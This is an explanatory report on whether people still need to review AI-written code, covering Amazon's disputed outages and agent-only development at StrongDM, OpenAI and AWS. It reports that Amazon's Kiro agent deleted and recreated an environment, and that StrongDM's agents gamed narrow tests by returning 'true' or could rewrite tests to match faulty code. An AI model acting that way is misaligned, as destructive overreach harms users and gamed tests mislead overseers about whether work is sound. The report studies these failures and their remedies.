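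Practitioners disagreed about some of the links. Some said automated review catches real security flaws, while others said it misses serious ones and gives people false confidence. They also disagreed about whether review rules cause delay. The researchers suggest that requiring human approval only for risky changes could shorten the wait, while requiring it for every change would lengthen it.

Agarwal and colleagues offer these explanations for others to test and do not claim to have confirmed any of them. Some of the articles came from companies with something to sell, and language models may have written others. A claim may also appear in hundreds of posts because people repeat each other. The public records give some support to the first link. Comments per pull request fell for both AI and human work, as they would if a heavier load affected everything a reviewer reads.

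### Asking people to explain their own work

Only 26% of LeadDev's respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Review records can't confirm or refute these answers, which may be wrong, since developers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster.

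Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to test understanding directly. They designed it for companies developing the most advanced AI, where an unnoticed flaw could end up in a trained model. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and study it before telling the team. The people responsible would then attend a meeting of about 90 minutes, at short notice, and explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find files but not to answer questions.

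People can't easily paste in a model's reply during a live meeting, whereas contributors can when LLVM's maintainers question them. At least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can. If the team can't answer for an important aspect, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work.

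In one of the paper's invented cases, a team had built a tool that ranks experimental runs and automatically promotes the best one. Colleagues had reviewed every pull request, and all the tests passed. When an auditor asked what happens to a run that stops early, the team's leader said the tool excludes it. A colleague then checked the code and found that the tool fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knew whether that had ever happened, and the team failed the audit. In another case, an engineer could not explain an odd test result but knew the possible causes and had recorded the question as open. That team passed because the audit tests what people understand rather than whether all their decisions were good.

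A company would only need to audit a random sample of its work. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would take 90 audits. The prospect of an audit might also make people read more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

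No company has yet tried these audits. The proposed pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, which is far too much for routine software changes. A finding of no gaps could also be hard to interpret, because the staff might understand their work well or the auditors might be asking the wrong questions. Planting a few pieces of work with known gaps in understanding could help test the auditors' questions, but it would be much harder than planting bugs in code.

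## Incidents and companies that stopped reading the code

Amazon had a series of outages between December 2025 and March 2026 that many commentators took as a warning about unchecked AI. In November 2026, Amazon released a product whose code its team had neither written nor read. Both cases bear on the value of human review, but most of the public evidence comes from leaked notes or from companies with a commercial interest.

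### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

In mid-December 2025, some customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, could not use a cost calculator for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* attributes the newspaper's account to four unnamed people. Amazon replied in February that the disruption had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

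In early March, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not pay or see prices. Amazon attributed the failure to an erroneous "software code deployment". It was one of four severe incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, put the outages on the agenda of a weekly operations meeting, and the Financial Times saw his email and a briefing note. Amazon then published a rebuttal.

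| Point in dispute | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| December disruption | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | User error: a misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool |
| Other AWS incidents linked to AI tools | At least one more | It is "entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |
| Retail outages | A "trend of incidents", with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors | Only one recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
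| Approval | Junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes | No new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools |

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. A role, or set of permissions, that is too broad lets an agent delete things it should not be able to touch. Amazon called the AI's involvement a "coincidence" because a person could have made the same mistake. Gizmodo replies that in this case an agent made it. Particle's *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* reports that Amazon also maintained that Kiro asks for authorization by default. Neither account establishes whether an engineer authorized the deletion, perhaps without reading the request, or the request never appeared.

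The two sides may be counting different things when they describe the retail outages. If an engineer asks a model for advice and then types the change, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. Amazon's count also covers only about a week of outages, while the trend in the briefing note went back to the third quarter of 2025, according to Roytburg. She adds that someone deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or a colleague may have corrected a wrong one.

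The Financial Times attributes the sign-off rule to Treadwell's briefing note, but Amazon denied it in its rebuttal and again to Fortune, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’*. Other publishers nevertheless presented the rule as fact, including The Decoder in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which cites only the Financial Times and so adds no independent evidence.

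NDTV reports that Business Insider saw internal Amazon documents about a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviews for changes to 335 critical retail systems. If that rule covered every change to those systems, Amazon could have tightened approval and still truthfully denied having a rule aimed at AI. Amazon has openly acknowledged one new human check. AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, after the December disruption.

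### Harm from advice

In the one retail incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's statement does not identify the outage or describe the advice.

This output was already advisory, so requiring people to approve a model's suggestions would not have helped. The engineer probably did not know how old the page was. Someone who opens an old wiki page may notice the date, a dead link or the name of a colleague who left years ago. A model's summary of the page can omit all of these clues.

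Suppose a company's wiki says engineers can safely restart a certain server during the day, which was true until the company moved its checkout system onto that server. A colleague who reviews the restart plan finds that it matches the documentation, and a test on a spare machine passes because no shoppers are using it. Checking what the server is running now would reveal the problem. The tool could make that check more likely by linking to the wiki page and showing when someone last edited it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* similarly recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources.

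Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error affect more than it should have. Limiting how far a mistake can spread is a good remedy because it works whether the mistake came from a model, a wiki or an engineer. But "unrelated" is too strong if the engineer would not have made the change without the bad advice.

Another Amazon team has tried to make advice easier to check. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu (2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms in the service behind Kiro. It has read-only access to the AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its actions only read information. Every claim in its report links to the query that produced it. In one case, an alarm sounded at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do.

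The agent tests its explanations against live records. In another investigation, errors on a new model looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% came from two groups, while the rest had none, which ruled out a general shortage. The agent also corrects documents that mislead it, so that later investigations don't repeat the error.

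Somarouthu does not report how often the diagnoses are wrong. The post mentions hundreds of stored corrections and thousands of completed runs, but a correction could concern anything from wording to a false conclusion. Engineers also can't correct errors they don't notice, and one woken at 2:46 a.m. to read a finished, confidently worded report may well miss some.

### Senior sign-off as a remedy

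Whether or not Amazon introduced the rule, other companies may consider one like it. A senior engineer is more likely to know that the checkout system has moved, and a junior engineer who has to defend a change to a senior colleague has a reason to check it first. On a system that takes customers' money, preventing one outage could pay for many reviews. Wharton recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers.

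A weakness of the rule is that it applies only if someone reports that AI was involved. The engineer who followed the wiki advice may have considered the change entirely their own work. Linux developers had the same problem with their disclosure tag, which few contributors used.

Requiring sign-off could also overload the senior engineers who give it. Suppose a senior engineer has five junior colleagues who each submit four AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take five hours a day. If only the riskiest tenth of changes needed sign-off, the reviews would take half an hour. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, and several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle. Amazon disputes that link.

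A better rule would require someone who knows the critical system to review every change to it, whether a person or a model wrote the change. This is closer to the two-review rule that NDTV describes than to the one Amazon denies. The rule should be used alongside limits on permissions and on how far a change can spread, since a reviewer will sometimes miss the problem.

Setting a target for how often engineers use an AI tool also encourages them to use it for work it does badly. Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use of its coding tool and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use.

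### Scenarios and copied services at StrongDM

Some teams have stopped reading code altogether, as Monperrus recommends for routine changes. In July 2025, three people at StrongDM, a security software company, started a team that would write no code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) adds the rule that people must not review the code either.

The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. Agents passed narrow tests by writing code that just returned "true", and an agent that can edit a test can also rewrite it to match faulty code. The team therefore uses "scenarios", which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase so the agent writing the code can't tailor its work to them. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers.

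A language model then judges the results, and the team calculates "satisfaction", the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The measure suits software that can behave differently each time, but it treats all failures alike. If 990 of 1,000 runs are satisfactory, the score is 99% whether the other ten showed a clumsy message or gave a fired employee access to the payroll. This difference matters for StrongDM because its product manages user permissions.

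Running scenarios against real services such as Slack and Jira would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so the team had agents build working copies of six services from their public documentation. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour. It checks the copies by testing whether software libraries written for the real services also work with them.

Aktagon's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) warns that shared blind spots are a risk here too. The outside libraries reduce that risk for the copied services, but not for the model's judgement of whether a user would be satisfied. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the copy, which makes responsibility hard to trace. StrongDM does, however, have people define what the system should do, the scenarios it must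 handle and its constraints.

By October 2025 the team had working demonstrations of its agent system, the copied services and the simulated users. It has since released a data storage system of about 32,000 lines of code. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use. Willison estimates this at $20,000 a month and considers it a serious drawback. Neither gives figures for defects or outages, or compares the work with what a conventional team could have done.

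### Rules and repairs at OpenAI

OpenAI began a similar experiment in August 2025. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that in five months a team of three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests and produced about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. The average pull request was nearly 670 lines. Engineers could review the changes but did not have to. A later account, ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code*, describes a stricter rule of no human code review.

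An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change, reviews it and asks other agents to review it until they approve it. To test the change, Codex starts its own copy of the application, operates it through a browser and reads the logs. It can record a video of a bug and another of the application after the fix. Engineers can set measurable goals, such as starting a service in under 800 milliseconds.

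Other software enforces the design. Each part of the application has fixed layers, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. When a change breaks this rule, the agent gets an error message with instructions for fixing it. When a reviewer or user finds a new kind of problem, the team can add a rule based on it.

Agents still copied bad patterns already in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They now have agents look for such patterns and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Engineers still choose the work, turn users' feedback into requirements and check the results. As the amount of code grew, the engineers' capacity to test the product became the bottleneck.

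The team also lets changes merge with few checks that can block them, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible where agents produce less code. The harm a mistake can do seems at least as important as the amount of code. The product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, who could tolerate a fault that would be unacceptable in a payment system.

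Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Nobody built the product by hand for comparison, so this is an informed guess. He also says the team does not know whether the design will stay coherent over several years, and that other projects should not expect the same results without a similar investment in tools.

### Checking code against a working original

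AWS Emulator, released in November 2026, imitates more than 200 AWS services on a programmer's computer, so people and agents can test software without using AWS itself. In *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, Goldberg (2026) says that thousands of agents wrote it and that the team neither wrote nor reviewed any of the code.

The idea came from an experiment in which Anthropic's agents built a compiler. Goldberg reasoned that agents could work alone if they had a precise specification and a working original to compare with. AWS met both conditions because it publishes descriptions of each service's operations, inputs, outputs and errors, and the real services are available for comparison.

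Sivasubramanian (2026), in *AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code*, explains that agents first write a test from the published description. For example, a test might check that after a program receives a message from a queue, the message stays hidden from other programs until a timer runs out. The agents correct the test until it passes on real AWS, then write and revise the emulator's code until it passes the same test.

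This largely solves the problem of an agent putting the same misunderstanding into its code and its test, because a test based on a misunderstanding would fail on real AWS. It doesn't help with behaviour that no test covers. Most software also has no finished original to copy. In the postcode example, there is no existing version of the online shop in which to look up the right rule.

Kiro produced a passable version of one service in about 15 minutes and a rough version of the rest over a weekend. Goldberg says that making it fit for customers took much more engineering, mostly on guardrails for the agents. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026) mentions documented limits involving permissions, regions and stored data. Sivasubramanian recalls that about twenty years ago, simulation and formal reasoning removed most of the timing faults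 from an important Amazon service before it ran on real servers. Tests in a real environment then found different problems.

Alchemy's *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* (2026) describes a similar project to improve another emulator, floci. Its agents patched about 30 services, each time because a test had passed on AWS but failed on floci. Alchemy wanted to offer the patches to floci's maintainers, but the agents produced them faster than anyone could reasonably review, so it kept them in its own version. Floci's users don't get the fixes unless they switch to that version.

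### Specifications, staged release and rollback

Teams without an original can write down rules that any correct program must obey. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, recommends detailed specifications and property-based testing in an interview with SE Radio (2026). In a property-based test, an engineer states a rule and software checks it on many generated inputs. For the postcode checker, the rule might be that adding a space never changes whether the shop accepts a valid postcode. The test covers far more cases than a few examples would, but somebody still has to think of the rule.

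Staged release catches some of the remaining faults. A company gives a new version to a few customers, watches for trouble and then extends it to others. Suppose a shop starts with 10,000 of its million customers. A fault that blocks one order in ten would be obvious almost at once. But a tax error that affects one customer in 50,000 has only about an 18% chance of affecting anyone in that group, and anyone affected may not notice.

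If trouble appears, the company can roll back to the previous version, but like a revert, this doesn't restore deleted data. The December disruption at AWS lasted 13 hours, which suggests that nobody could quickly reverse what had happened.

### What is missing from a failure rate

An incident report can establish how a failure happened, which lets other companies check whether it could happen to them. Any company whose engineers consult a model that reads its internal wiki can learn from Amazon's case, even though the details are disputed. But a report of one failure doesn't show how often similar advice was sound.

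Amazon's statement that only one recent incident involved AI doesn't establish that its tools are safe either, because Amazon has not published the percentage of changes that engineers made with AI. If there were four incidents in total, AI's share of them would be disproportionately high if engineers had used it on 10% of their changes, but low if they had used it on 80%. Even with that percentage, four incidents would be too few to support a firm conclusion.

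The success stories have the opposite bias. If twenty teams stopped reading their code and seventeen started again after bad experiences, the public might hear only from the other three. OpenAI and Amazon also sell coding agents, and StrongDM promotes its software factory. Their accounts are good evidence that a small, skilled team can build usable software without reading the code, at least for several months, but not that most teams could.

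Lopopolo writes that OpenAI's product "ships, deploys, breaks, and gets fixed", but does not count the breaks. Even if none of the 1,500 pull requests had caused a serious fault, Lijo's shortcut would only put the failure rate below 0.2%. Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 40% of errors. Under the cost rule, that failure rate would justify skipping the review if each error costs $20,000. If each error costs $1 million, the company would need about 24,000 pull requests without a serious fault to justify skipping it.

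AWS Emulator is the case where outsiders have the best chance of measuring a failure rate. Its source code is public, and anyone with an AWS account can send the same request to the emulator and the real service and compare the answers.
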